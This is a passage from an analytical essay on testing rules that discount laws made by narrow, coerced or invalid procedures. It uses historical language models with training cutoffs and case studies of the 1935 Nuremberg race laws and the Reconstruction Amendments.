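*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates and criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Talkie has more varied sources, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) lists as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developer news site daily.dev gives the five cutoffs for Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich.

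A model's training cutoff determines which laws it can usefully score. A model with a 1913 cutoff could score Prohibition without having trained on what followed, and one with a 1930 or 1933 cutoff could do the same for the Nuremberg laws. None of these models would help with the Fugitive Slave Act, because their training text includes the Civil War and abolition. By 1913 many leading American historians regarded Reconstruction as a disaster, so a model from that year would also score the Reconstruction Amendments with hindsight, and later historians have rejected that view.

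Researchers check a cutoff by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of dated events, which they call surprise. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a description with its year and calculated

bits per byte = *L* / (ln 2 × *n*),

where *L* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text, and *n* is the text's length in bytes. For example, if *L* is 83 for a 100-byte description, the surprise is about 1.2 bits per byte. A model with a real cutoff should show higher values for later events. The historical models did, with surprise starting to climb around their cutoffs, while a modern comparison model stayed fairly flat. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise for Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature.

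The surprise test is too coarse to show that a model is free of hindsight. Liu ran a version of it on a Chinese model with a nominal cutoff of 1840 and found that surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that made up much of the training text ended in 1820. The test also missed later material that Liu already knew was in the training text.

Direct questions catch some of what the surprise test misses. Luo and colleagues asked the models about individual events, and the models could describe at most 0.9% of those after their cutoffs. This is only limited reassurance, because the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions could correctly date and describe only 6.2% of events before its cutoff. One of the leaks was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which ended much of Jim Crow and was discussed in the training data of a model meant to stop at 1913. Some journals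 in that data were dated by the year their series began, so the filter let through volumes published decades later.

Later information has also leaked into Talkie. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier, smaller version could answer questions about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the released model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. That knowledge would compromise a test on the Nuremberg laws. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help train Talkie for conversation, and acknowledge that this made its behavior less true to the period.

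A tester can avoid the conversational training by using the base model and comparing the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers. This method also suits Talkie, whose base version did best of the open models that Underwood and colleagues scored this way. They found that models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones at writing free-form answers. The fixed answers should concern facts in the file, such as whether the people who stood to profit from a bill had drafted it. If the tester asks whether the bill was just, the answer will mostly reflect opinions common in print at the time.

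### People who left little in print

Even a model with a perfect cutoff would reproduce the gaps in the written record. Yakura and colleagues warn that surviving texts over-represent literate people with ties to institutions, and that archiving and digitization can worsen the imbalance. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations, which need progressively stronger support.

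This is a serious limitation for law-discounting rules, because the missing people are often the ones an unjust law harmed. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which helped silence the people who could have testified against slavery. A model trained on the surviving print could easily treat the scarcity of objections to a slave code as acceptance. Petitions, court testimony and the narratives of people who escaped can fill part of the gap, but a tester has to look for them deliberately and give them more weight than their share of the archive.

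### Laws with no single date

All of this assumes a single day of enactment, but some laws have several possible dates. Congress proposed the Prohibition amendment in December 1917, the last state needed to ratify it did so in January 1919, and it took effect a year later. The ratification date seems the best choice because it was the last point at which lawmakers could have stopped the amendment by voting no.

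Judge-made rules are harder to date. In 1842 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a railroad did not owe compensation to an engineer injured by a fellow employee's carelessness. Courts elsewhere adopted the same rule at different times, and legislatures largely replaced it with workers' compensation in the 1910s. The Massachusetts rule can at least be dated from its leading case, but coverture has no clear starting date because it developed over centuries of English practice before American courts adopted it.

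Judge-made rules also lack much of the usual evidence. There is no legislative roll call, and in Massachusetts the governor appointed the judges. A tester measuring how broad the franchise was must either use the electorate that chose the governor or record that nobody voted for the judges.

Whether a rule flags a law can depend on which date the tester treats as its enactment. Suppose a court first upheld a fishmongers' monopoly as a custom in 1780, when 10% of the town's adults could vote, and the council wrote it into a bylaw in 1890, when 45% could. A rule that flags laws made when fewer than 40% of adults could vote would flag the monopoly as of 1780 but not as of 1890. The most defensible policy is probably to score judge-made law as of the date a court in the relevant place first clearly adopts it, and again whenever a legislature or high court deliberately reaffirms it. The tester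 should settle this policy before calculating any scores, and should report every score.

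## Valid procedure and the Nuremberg race laws of 1935

The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the Nuremberg race laws on 15 September 1935. Because they have an exact date, unlike coverture, they are a convenient first case for the simplest law-discounting rule, which gives a law full weight if lawmakers made it by a valid procedure and discounts it otherwise.

One of the two race laws, the Reich Citizenship Law, reserved full political rights for people of "German or related blood". The other, the Law for the Protection of German Blood and German Honor (the Blood Law), banned marriage and extramarital sex between Jews and citizens of such blood. It also barred Jews from employing female citizens of such blood as household workers if the women were under 45. By the end of 1940 courts had convicted 1,911 people of "race defilement", according to Gruchmann (1995), in *"Blutschutzgesetz"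 und Justiz*.

### Three strengths of the procedural rule

A law passes the formal test, the weakest version of the rule, as long as lawmakers followed the procedures in force at the time. This test resembles the pedigree thesis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes as the view that a rule's legal validity depends on social facts such as who issued it.

A stronger version, the Fuller test, adds demands from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller argued that anyone who wants to govern by law has to meet eight requirements:

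1. Lawmakers state general rules instead of deciding each case as it comes.
2. They publish the rules.
3. The rules apply to future conduct, not past conduct.
4. People can understand the rules.
5. The rules do not contradict each other.
6. People are able to obey the rules.
7. The rules stay reasonably stable.
8. Officials act in line with the rules as announced.

Fuller's eight requirements concern how a government rules, not what it is trying to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* lists generality, clarity, publicity and stability among the formal principles of the rule of law. In principle, a law could treat a minority cruelly and still meet all eight requirements, though Fuller believed that cruel governments would find this difficult in practice.

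The strongest version, the open-competition test, also requires that voters chose the lawmaking body in free elections and that opponents could stand for office, speak and vote against the bill.

### A law drafted overnight

The idea behind the Blood Law went back to at least 1930, when Nazi deputies led by Wilhelm Frick proposed prison for "racial treason". By July 1935 Frick was interior minister and had decided to ban mixed marriages. He told registrars to postpone such weddings until the ban was issued. The ban stalled because the ministries wanted it to cover only "full Jews", people whose parents and grandparents were all Jewish, while the party also wanted to include people of partly Jewish descent.

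Hitler ended the delay at the Nazi Party's annual rally in Nuremberg. He had called the Reichstag there for the last day of the rally, originally to pass only a law on the national flag. On 14 September, the day before the session, Interior Ministry officials received sudden orders to come to Nuremberg and draft a law on marriage and sex. Hitler rejected their first draft and demanded four versions of differing severity. That night he also asked for a citizenship law by morning.

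Hitler chose the mildest version of the Blood Law, then crossed out the clause that limited it to "full Jews". But he ordered the official news agency to keep the limit in its report, so German newspaper readers could learn of a restriction that was not in the law.

Much of the best-known detail about that night comes from Bernhard Lösener, one of the officials who drafted the laws. He wrote a memoir in 1950 to explain and justify his actions, so he had a motive to stress the haste. Gruchmann concludes that the deadline may have surprised the Justice Ministry but the content could not have.

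On 15 September a special session of the Reichstag unanimously enacted the laws. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nuremberg Race Laws* describes film of Reichstag president Hermann Göring reading the preamble. The official gazette printed the laws the next day. The Blood Law took effect on 17 September, except for the clause on household employees, which took effect in January 1936.

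Neither law defined who was a Jew. Both left the details to ministers, and officials continued to disagree, as the National WWII Museum's *The Nuremberg Race Laws* notes. A decree of 14 November defined a Jew as anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents. A person with two also counted if, for example, they belonged to the Jewish religious community or had a Jewish spouse. Later that month the government extended the marriage ban to Roma and Black people. The Reichstag did not vote on the definition or the extension, so even its compliant deputies never decided whom the laws would cover.

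### The chain back to the Enabling Act

Most Nazi statutes did not go through the Reichstag. Under the Enabling Act of March 1933, the cabinet could make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. Unlike those laws, which open with a statement that the government has adopted them, the Nuremberg laws open with a statement that the Reichstag has.

The Reichstag passed the Nuremberg laws, and the Weimar constitution of 1919 had already empowered it to legislate. *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* (2006), an exhibition text from the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, therefore oversimplifies their legal basis when it describes all Nazi lawmaking as based on the Enabling Act.

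The Nuremberg race laws depended indirectly on the Enabling Act, which gave the cabinet the power to make laws. In July 1933 the cabinet used that power to make the Nazi Party the only legal party. That November, voters could therefore only approve or reject a single list of Nazis and selected guests, which took all 661 seats in the Reichstag. This Reichstag passed the race laws in 1935.

The Enabling Act changed the constitution, so two-thirds of the Reichstag's members had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. On 23 March 1933, 444 deputies voted for it and 94, all Social Democrats, voted against. Another 109 were absent. The government had annulled the seats of all 81 Communists, using an emergency decree issued after the Reichstag building burned in February. By the day of the vote, all the Communist deputies and 26 Social Democrats were in custody or on the run,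 according to *Otto Wels* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2023), a volume from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group.

The case for the Enabling Act's validity rests partly on its outward form. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, documents that deputies formally introduced the bill and the Reichstag decided it by roll call. The Reichsrat, which represented the German states, approved it unanimously. Earlier parliaments had also passed enabling acts, notably during the crisis of 1923, although those were narrower.

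Defenders can also argue that the Act would have passed even if all 109 absent deputies had attended and voted no, since it would still have had 444 of 647 votes, or 68.6%. The Deutscher Bundestag text likewise states that the Communists' votes could not have blocked the Act.

But this calculation assumes that the 444 would have voted the same way in a free session. Nazi stormtroopers and SS men had massed around the opera house where the Reichstag met. Hitler and Frick had also won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises they mostly broke, such as a guarantee of basic rights and a Reichstag committee to check new laws.

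Critics add that the government had no right to remove elected deputies, whom the constitution protected from arrest. *Ermächtigungsgesetz angenommen*, from German History in Documents and Images, calls the Communists' exclusion unlawful and the Enabling Act a "pseudo-legal" basis for the dictatorship. The validity of the Reichsrat's approval is also doubtful, because the Nazis had just taken over several of the state governments that sent delegates to it.

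Weimar jurists disagreed about whether a parliament may use its power to amend a constitution to abolish the constitution itself. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary on the Weimar constitution, recognized no limits on what an amendment could do. Carl Schmitt argued in 1928 that there were limits, but he welcomed the Enabling Act in 1933. According to the Deutscher Bundestag text, the Act's validity is still in dispute.

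### The formal test passes the laws

The Nuremberg laws met the procedural requirements in force in September 1935. The Reichstag adopted them, Hitler and the responsible ministers signed them, and the official gazette published them. The constitution guaranteed all Germans equality before the law, but the Reichstag could override that guarantee with a two-thirds majority, and it voted unanimously.

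A few years earlier, the Reichsrat could have objected to laws like these. The cabinet had abolished it in February 1934, even though the Enabling Act protected its existence. The government's defenders could cite a law the one-party Reichstag had passed two weeks before the abolition, which let the cabinet make new constitutional law. A government that can rewrite the procedure in this way will always pass a test based only on whether it followed the procedure.

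An analyst could make the formal test stricter by asking whether every link in the chain was valid. The score would depend on a dispute about the Enabling Act that lawyers have not settled in over ninety years. It would also be hard to decide how far back to trace the chain. The United States Constitution took effect after nine states had ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, required all thirteen state legislatures to approve any change. A test that traced every chain to its origin could flag all American federal law.

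The formal test therefore misses the Nuremberg laws unless the analyst extends it in a way that threatens many ordinary laws too.

### The Fuller test gives an arguable result

The table scores the two laws on what an observer could have known when the gazette appeared.

| Requirement | Evidence in mid-September 1935 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | The laws apply to whole classes of people | Met |
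| Publication | The gazette printed the full text | Met |
| Future conduct only | Existing marriages remain valid | Met |
| Clarity | Neither law defines "Jew" | Not met |
| No contradictions | The two laws do not conflict | Met |
| Possible to obey | People could avoid the banned acts | Met |
| Stability | Ministers may add rules by decree | Unknown |
| Officials follow the rules | Enforcement has not begun | Unknown |

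The failure on clarity is serious. The Blood Law threatened people with prison for marriages between Jews and non-Jewish Germans but did not define who was Jewish, and defendants later relied on the news agency's report that it covered only "full Jews". The November decree largely fixed this, but it came two months after enactment, so it cannot count as evidence of how clear the law was when it was enacted.

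Even so, the laws meet five of the six requirements that an observer could judge. If the discount weight is the share of requirements met, it is 0.83, or 0.63 if the two unknowns count as failures. Both figures are above the 0.4 threshold used for the Quay Trading Act. Requiring a law to meet all eight would flag the Nuremberg laws, but also every other law that leaves an important term for officials to define.

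The later enforcement of the laws looks much worse. The first implementing decree limited the offense of extramarital relations to sexual intercourse, but in December 1936 Germany's highest court extended it to other sexual acts. Hitler had exempted women from punishment, yet the Gestapo, the secret police, locked them up. From mid-1937 it also detained men who had already served their sentences. In 1942 a court in Nuremberg sentenced Leo Katzenberger, a 68-year-old Jewish merchant, to death for an alleged affair. The Blood Law did not allow the death penalty, so the judges also applied a wartime decree against people who exploited the blackout.

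All of this comes from Gruchmann, and none of it can enter the score because that would be hindsight leakage. Fuller's last requirement is that official conduct match the rule, so nobody can score it on the day a law passes, before officials have applied the law.

Fuller might have objected to scoring one statute at a time anyway. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argues that the existence of a legal system is always a matter of degree. For him, the right question about Nazi Germany was how much of a legal system had survived. An analyst who follows him can score the government's record up to September 1935, which was already poor. In July 1934 the cabinet had retroactively declared a series of political murders lawful. In June 1935 it had changed the criminal code to let courts punish acts that no statute forbade, by analogy with acts that were forbidden.

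Officials had also begun to enforce the marriage ban before it became law. During the summer of 1935, some registrars refused to marry Jews to non-Jews, and several courts supported them. The local court in Wetzlar treated the party's racial principles as binding law. A court in Königsberg disagreed, holding that a principle binds people only once it has become a statute, but a higher court overruled that decision.

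On this wider record, the regime scores badly on retroactive rules and on officials' respect for the law, and an analyst could reasonably flag everything it enacted. The result of the Fuller test therefore depends on whether users apply it to the statute or to the legal system, and they would have to choose before seeing the results.

### What Hart and Fuller disagreed about

Fuller was replying to H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher who led the defense of legal positivism. Positivists hold that whether something is law is a separate question from whether it is good. The main example in Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, is a German woman who reported her husband's insults about Hitler to the authorities in 1944. After the war she said she had acted lawfully, but a court convicted her in 1949.

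Hart believed that the court had treated the Nazi statute as void, and he thought it was wrong to do so. He argued that it would have been more honest to pass an openly retrospective law against such informers, because that would have shown that punishing her meant sacrificing an important principle. In Gross's (2021) summary, Hart thought that some laws are too evil to obey but are still laws, while Fuller denied that the worst of them were law at all.

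Fuller found nothing shocking in the idea that a dictatorship covered in a "tinsel of legal form" could stop having a legal system. But he accepted that German courts could not simply cancel everything from the Nazi years, since twelve years of ordinary transactions depended on it. (Gustav Radbruch, a former German justice minister, wanted to deny validity only to intolerably unjust statutes, which means judging their content.)

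The formal test for discounting a law uses a positivist standard of validity, but Hart never claimed that a valid law is good or shows what people value. He would have expected the Nuremberg laws to pass the test.

Fuller's position is more promising. If governments that do terrible things also tend to rule by secret, retroactive or ignored laws, then poor legality is a useful warning sign. The abstract of *The impossibility of an exterminatory legality* gives this some support. According to it, law shaped the daily life of Jews under the Nazis, but its role did not extend to the extermination program. Rundle (2012), in *Law and daily life*, notes that historians tend to treat the pogrom of November 1938 as the end of "daily life" under the anti-Jewish laws.

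This supports Fuller more on the mass murder than on the Nuremberg laws, which date from the earlier period, when persecution still took a legal form. Hart made a similar point in his 1965 review of *The Morality of Law*, writing that poisoners also have principles of good technique, but nobody calls those principles moral. However, Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, finds that Hart seems to affirm in some writings and deny in others that legality is necessary for law to exist.

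Gross argues that both men misunderstood the history. They accepted Radbruch's view that German lawyers had been positivists who felt bound to apply any statute, however evil. In fact, many judges had resisted the Weimar Republic's laws by appealing to higher values, and Nazi jurists wanted to merge law with the supposed morality of the German people. Courts were ready to disregard even Nazi statutes when it suited them.

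One of Gross's examples is a problem for every rule that scores statutes at enactment. Under the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, a person kept the capacity to hold legal rights until death. The Nazis neither amended nor repealed that provision. Instead, scholars argued that only members of the German people had legal capacity, and judges adopted this view, comparing Jews to the dead. A procedural test would score the Code by how lawmakers adopted it in 1896 and find no later enactment to flag.

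### The open-competition test and its price

The open-competition test easily flags the Nuremberg laws without hindsight, because anyone in September 1935 could have known that all parties except the Nazi Party were illegal and that the Reichstag contained no opposition. The breadth of the franchise would have been a much worse guide. Almost every German adult, including most Jews, had been entitled to vote in November 1933, but the ballot offered only the Nazi list.

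The odds calculation from the Quay Trading Act shows why a weight near zero makes sense. The deputies of 1935 would have approved whatever Hitler put before them, so the laws were about equally likely to pass whether or not Germans wanted them, and the vote should barely change the odds.

Many Germans may still have wanted the laws. The historian Otto Dov Kulka argues that even people who were not politically active favored tougher antisemitic laws in 1935. Evidence of that support has to come from other sources, because a unanimous vote in a one-party parliament doesn't show what the public wanted.

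The drawback of the open-competition test is that it treats all the regime's legislation alike. In August 1933 the cabinet used the Enabling Act to adopt a law on checks, which put an international convention into effect and is still in force in Germany. In 1934 the government issued a national traffic code. The test gives both the same low weight as the Blood Law, because it only identifies a regime whose laws are poor evidence and doesn't distinguish the wicked laws from the others.

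Ernst Fraenkel was a Jewish labor lawyer who practiced in Berlin until he fled in 1938. His book *The Dual State* (1941) describes a "normative state", in which courts and officials applied statutes, alongside a "prerogative state", in which the party and the police acted without legal limits. Businesses could still enforce most contracts because a capitalist economy needed predictable rules, but the prerogative state could take over any matter by declaring it political.

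Fraenkel's account explains why legal checks could work normally under a murderous government. But it would not fix the procedural rule, because the Blood Law operated in both the normative state and the prerogative state. Ordinary courts tried people under a published statute, and the Gestapo then detained some of them without one. An analyst who gave full weight to everything in the normative state would give full weight to much of the legal persecution of Jews.

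Losing the checks law matters little, since Denmark, Norway and Sweden had adopted the same convention through elected parliaments. The loss would be greater for a country that had never had free elections, because the test would leave an analyst with almost no law from which to learn what its people valued.

Passing the test is no assurance either. Many American states banned interracial marriage through legislatures that did face opposition parties.

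The open-competition test also produces a false alarm. On 20 September 1945 the Allied Control Council, made up of the American, British, French and Soviet commanders in occupied Germany, repealed the Enabling Act and both Nuremberg laws. The repeal counts as progress because it ended a practice that almost everyone now condemns. But no German had voted for any of the commanders, so the test flags the repeal as firmly as the laws it repealed.

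## Coerced ratification and the Reconstruction Amendments

Like the Allied commanders in Germany, the victors in the American Civil War imposed laws that almost everyone now admires. Congress and the Union army pushed the defeated South into ratifying three constitutional amendments. The Thirteenth abolished slavery, the Fourteenth established birthright citizenship and equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth barred racial discrimination in voting. These are awkward cases for a rule that discounts laws made under coercion, because the rule would discount them too.

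The coercion rule gives a weight of 0 to any law that would have failed if no one had shut out lawmakers entitled to vote or threatened to penalize lawmakers for voting no. The rule is appealing because a coerced vote, such as one cast because soldiers will otherwise stay, is poor evidence of what lawmakers think. It easily flags the Nuremberg laws, which a one-party Reichstag passed.

### How the three amendments passed

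An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and ratification by three-fourths of the states. *The Lawfulness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (Crum, 2022) describes how irregular this process was for all three Reconstruction Amendments.

The Senate passed the Thirteenth Amendment in April 1864 and the House in January 1865, during the Civil War. Hardly any Southerners took part, because most had left Congress when their states seceded. After the war, President Andrew Johnson appointed governors for the defeated states and pressed those states to ratify. On 18 December 1865, Secretary of State William Seward announced that 27 of the 36 states had ratified, the exact number needed. Eight of the 27 had joined the Confederacy. Four of these had ratified early, under Unionist governments that depended on the army. The other four, South Carolina, Alabama, North Carolina and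 Georgia, ratified in November and December 1865 under Johnson's pressure.

Congress had met two weeks before Seward's announcement and refused to seat the South's newly elected members. Southern states were passing Black Codes, which used vagrancy and labor laws to force freed people back into something close to slavery. Emancipation was also about to increase the South's power, because the Constitution had counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats and would now count all of the freed people, though they could not vote. Contemporaries estimated that the South would gain about fifteen seats.

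Congress passed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866 without Southern members, by 120 votes in the House and 33 in the Senate. If every Southern seat had been filled, it would have needed 162 and 48, according to *Originalism and the Ratification of the Fourteenth Amendment* (Colby 2013). Tennessee ratified within about a month, after its officials arrested opposing legislators and dragged them into the chamber to make up a quorum. The other ten former Confederate states rejected the amendment. Virginia's lower house voted against it 74 to 1, and both chambers in Mississippi, Florida and Louisiana rejected it unanimously.

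Congress responded by passing the first Reconstruction Act over Johnson's veto on 2 March 1867. The Act declared that the ten states had no legal governments and put them under five military commanders. To escape military rule, a state had to write a new constitution, give Black men the vote, and ratify the Fourteenth Amendment. A second act, passed three weeks later, required the commanders to register voters and hold elections for constitutional conventions. Six of the ten states had ratified by mid-July 1868.

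By then two Northern states had withdrawn their ratifications. Ohio's legislature did so in January 1868, complaining that the amendment was "contrary to the best interests of the white race." New Jersey's legislature followed, over its governor's veto. On 20 July Seward counted 29 ratifications among the 37 states, one more than the amendment needed, but said he was unsure whether the Ohio and New Jersey withdrawals were valid. Congress counted both states the next day. Georgia ratified that day, so Seward's final proclamation, on 28 July, listed 30 states, or 28 without the two that had withdrawn.

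Most of the Southern states were back in Congress when Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment in February 1869, by 145 to 44 in the House and 39 to 13 in the Senate. Virginia, Mississippi and Texas still had no members, and Georgia had none in the Senate. In April Congress required Virginia, Mississippi and Texas to ratify the Fifteenth as well before they could return.

Congress treated Georgia more harshly. White legislators there had expelled 28 Black colleagues in September 1868, and the legislature rejected the Fifteenth Amendment in March 1869. That December, Congress put the state back under military oversight and made ratification a condition of its second readmission. On 30 March 1870, Secretary of State Hamilton Fish announced that 29 states had ratified the amendment. He included New York, which had withdrawn its ratification in January, but left out Georgia, which had ratified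 in February.

### Scoring each amendment

All three amendments fail the coercion rule. Without the states that ratified under direct pressure from Johnson or Congress, the Thirteenth had 23 of the 27 ratifications it needed, the Fourteenth had 23 of 28 and the Fifteenth had 26 of 28. The answer key counts the amendments as progress, so these three results are false alarms.

The rule treats a narrow shortfall the same as a large one, so a graded version might be fairer. At each stage, the graded version divides the votes a law won freely by the votes it needed, counting excluded lawmakers as opponents. The lower result becomes the discount weight. The table adds the Enabling Act of 1933 for comparison.

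| Law | Free votes in the legislature | Free ratifications by states | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenth Amendment | Enough; the South had left by choice | 23 of 27 needed | 0.85 |
| Fourteenth Amendment | 33 of 44 needed in the Senate | 23 of 28 needed | 0.75 |
| Fifteenth Amendment | 39 of 40 needed in the Senate | 26 of 28 needed | 0.93 |
| Enabling Act | 340 of 432 needed | Not required | 0.79 |

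The Senate figures count only the senators who voted plus the missing Southerners, so the Fourteenth Amendment needs 44 votes here rather than the 48 a full Senate would require.

Some of these scores are firmer than others. The Fourteenth's score doesn't depend on whether states can rescind a ratification, because leaving out Ohio and New Jersey would cut it to 21 of 28 ratifications, which is also 0.75. The Thirteenth would fall to 0.70 if the four early Unionist governments also counted as coerced. The Fifteenth fell three yes votes short in the Senate, but this overstates the opposition, since the fourteen senators who did not vote included Radical Republicans who thought the amendment too weak.

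None of the amendments falls below the 0.4 threshold used for the Quay Trading Act, but neither does the Enabling Act. The Nazis and their nationalist allies held 340 of the 647 seats in the Reichstag and presumably voted for it without being threatened. They supplied 79% of the two-thirds majority, a larger share than the Fourteenth Amendment won freely in the Senate. Any threshold high enough to flag the Enabling Act therefore also flags the Fourteenth Amendment.

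### A freer vote or a broader one

The coercion rule also conflicts with a rule based on how broad the franchise was. The Southern legislatures that rejected the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866 were free to refuse, but only white men had elected them. The legislatures that ratified it in 1868 did so under military supervision, after elections in which Black men voted for the first time.

Suppose 60% of a state's adults are Black and half the adults of each race are men. If only white men can vote, franchise breadth is 20%. Letting Black men vote raises it to 50%, minus the share of adults barred as former Confederates. A rule based on franchise breadth gives more weight to the legislature elected by Black and white men, while the coercion rule gives more weight to the earlier one elected only by white men.

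Crum puts turnout among newly enfranchised Black men at between 70% and 90%, and says they formed effective majorities of the electorate in five states. A defender of the amendment could therefore argue that the 1868 votes were the first real expression of what Southerners wanted.

Colby considers this argument and rejects it. The new electorates left out many former Confederates, and other white voters stayed home because they could see that Congress would get its way. The legislators elected could not realistically refuse to ratify. He doubts that Georgia's legislature, which soon expelled its Black members, would have ratified without the threat.

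Colby is right that a legislature's vote to ratify is weak evidence of support for the amendment when the legislature had no choice. But the elections were informative, because voters decided whether to hold a convention and whether to approve the new constitution, and then chose the legislators. Black voters overwhelmingly backed the party that had written the amendment, which is decent evidence that they wanted it. The votes of 1866 were freer, but Black Southerners were excluded from them, so those votes are not evidence of what Black Southerners wanted.

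### Defences of the ratifications

Hardly anyone now wants to remove the amendments from the Constitution, but lawyers have long disagreed about why they are valid. A defence of their validity reconciles them with the coercion rule only if it shows that there was less coercion than there seems to have been, or that the amendments didn't need the coerced votes. If it shows only that coerced votes can make valid law, the amendments are still an exception to the rule.

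John Harrison's defence, as Crum summarizes it, rests on three premises. The first is that a government in actual control of a state can bind that state, even if it took power unlawfully. The second is that the provisional Southern governments were in actual control. The third is that consent given under threat still binds, as when a defeated country signs a peace treaty. In *The Lawfulness of the Reconstruction Amendments* (2001), Harrison adds that certainty about the text of the Constitution is more fundamental than the autonomy of the states.

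These premises do not help the rule, because people don't read a peace treaty as a record of what the loser wanted. More usefully, Harrison also doubts that anyone extorted the ratifications. By his account, they resulted mainly from Congress having created the new state governments, so the threat was probably unnecessary. If so, the Fourteenth Amendment had enough free ratifications, but its weight would still be 0.75 because Congress had excluded the Southern senators.

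Bruce Ackerman accepts that the amendments broke the rules. He points out that Congress counted the Southern governments' ratifications of the Thirteenth, excluded Southern members from its vote on the Fourteenth, and then declared most of those governments illegal. But he argues that the American people can change their Constitution outside the formal process if a proposal survives long public argument and its supporters win repeated elections. He thinks Reconstruction met that standard, and that the Republican victory of November 1868 settled the matter.

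Ackerman's argument could rescue the rule because it offers election results as evidence of consent instead of the coerced votes. But the Fourteenth Amendment became law in July 1868, so counting that November's election would be hindsight leakage. The Republican landslide of 1866 came early enough to count and followed a campaign largely about the amendment, but it shows only what Northern voters wanted. Crum also notes that Ackerman's process ended before Congress proposed the Fifteenth Amendment, so the argument does not cover it.

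Another defence is that only loyal states counted. Several Radical Republicans said so at the time, and Akhil Amar and Christopher Green have revived the idea. Green's *The History of the Loyal Denominator* (2018) argues that a state has a vote on amendments only while it is entitled to seats in Congress, and that the rebel states were not entitled to seats until Congress was satisfied of their loyalty. By mid-February 1867, 19 of the 25 loyal states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, just over three-fourths. On this view, the amendment was already law when Congress passed the Reconstruction Act, and Ohio and New Jersey withdrew their ratifications too late.

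If the premises hold, this defence saves the rule for the Fourteenth Amendment, which needed no coerced votes. But Congress never adopted the loyal count, and Seward's announcement of the Thirteenth expressly used all 36 states as the total. The loyal count also makes the Fifteenth harder to defend. Crum calculates that it would have needed 20 of 26 states and had only 18 beyond dispute. Reaching 20 would have required counting both New York, which had withdrawn its ratification, and Indiana, where Democratic legislators had resigned en masse to prevent a quorum.

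The loyal count has a worse defect for anyone who uses law as evidence of human values. It leaves out everyone in the rebel states, including millions of freed people who had not chosen to secede.

Colby instead argues against originalists, who hold that judges should give the Constitution the meaning it had when people ratified it, usually on the ground that a large majority agreed to be bound by it. He says no such majority freely agreed to the Fourteenth Amendment, so this reason for following the original meaning doesn't apply to it. He accepts that the amendment is valid law and bases its present authority on its moral force and near-universal support. Like a discounting rule, his argument separates whether a law is valid from how well it records consent. It supports giving the amendment a low weight, since today's support cannot count toward a score for 1868.

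Crum gives the rule more support, at least on the Fifteenth Amendment, because he shows that much of the South ratified that amendment freely. Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina were not required to ratify it, and Black voters had helped elect their legislatures. The historian David Kyvig suspects that these states felt pressured when they saw Georgia lose its self-government. The dates weaken that suspicion, because all six had ratified by mid-November 1869 and Congress did not reimpose military oversight on Georgia until December. Congress had already refused to seat Georgia's members before the six states ratified, however.

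By Crum's account, the Fifteenth Amendment would still have been two states short of ratification without Virginia, Mississippi and Texas. He also argues that democracies must sometimes take extraordinary steps to protect themselves from racist and antidemocratic forces. That may well justify what Congress did, but it does not make the three states' consent any freer.

### Comparing the coercion with the exclusion it ended

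One possible repair is to discount a coerced law only if the coercion left fewer of the adults governed by that law with a real say in choosing lawmakers. A real say must include the chance to vote for the government's opponents, because otherwise the German ballot of November 1933 would count as giving voters one.

The Fourteenth Amendment passes this test. Crum cites a count of just over 47,000 former Confederates who lost the vote in five Southern states, while the first Reconstruction Act, together with laws for the western territories and the District of Columbia, extended the vote to about 80% of the country's Black men. The Fifteenth Amendment passes too, since the same Act required Virginia, Mississippi and Texas to let Black men vote. The Enabling Act still fails, because the Nazis shut out elected deputies and gave no say to anyone who had lacked one.

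Someone could have stated the repaired rule in 1868. It needs only counts of adults and voters, and the principle behind it was already part of the debate. The Constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government, and some Radicals argued that this guarantee allowed Congress to secure the vote for Black men. Amar now uses the same guarantee to defend the Reconstruction Acts.

The rule assumes that everyone a law governs should be counted. An opponent in 1868 would have objected that the two sides were fighting over exactly this, since they disagreed about whether Black Southerners' consent mattered. But anyone who wants to learn human values from law needs this assumption anyway, and the rule doesn't assume that Black men had a right to vote or that the amendment was just. The rule also counts women, whom the Reconstruction Acts left without a vote, so applying it consistently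 would have embarrassed many Republicans too.

Hindsight can still influence the choice of repair. An analyst in 1868 could have reached the opposite result by using another principle of the time, such as each state's right to decide who votes. The repair seems defensible on its merits, but a tester who adopts it after seeing the coercion rule fail on these amendments should not count them as evidence that the repair works.

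The repaired rule also still flags the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Johnson's pressure in 1865 gave no new group the vote, and his loyalty requirements kept some white men from voting for delegates to the conventions that rebuilt the state governments. An analyst could avoid flagging the amendment by counting the people it freed, but the score would then depend on what the law did instead of how lawmakers made it.

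## Breadth of the franchise and the Jim Crow statutes

Southern legislatures passed many of the first segregation laws while Black men could still legally vote. A rule that discounts laws for a narrow franchise therefore fits the Jim Crow statutes less well than the South's notorious record of keeping Black citizens from the polls suggests.

### Three versions of the rule

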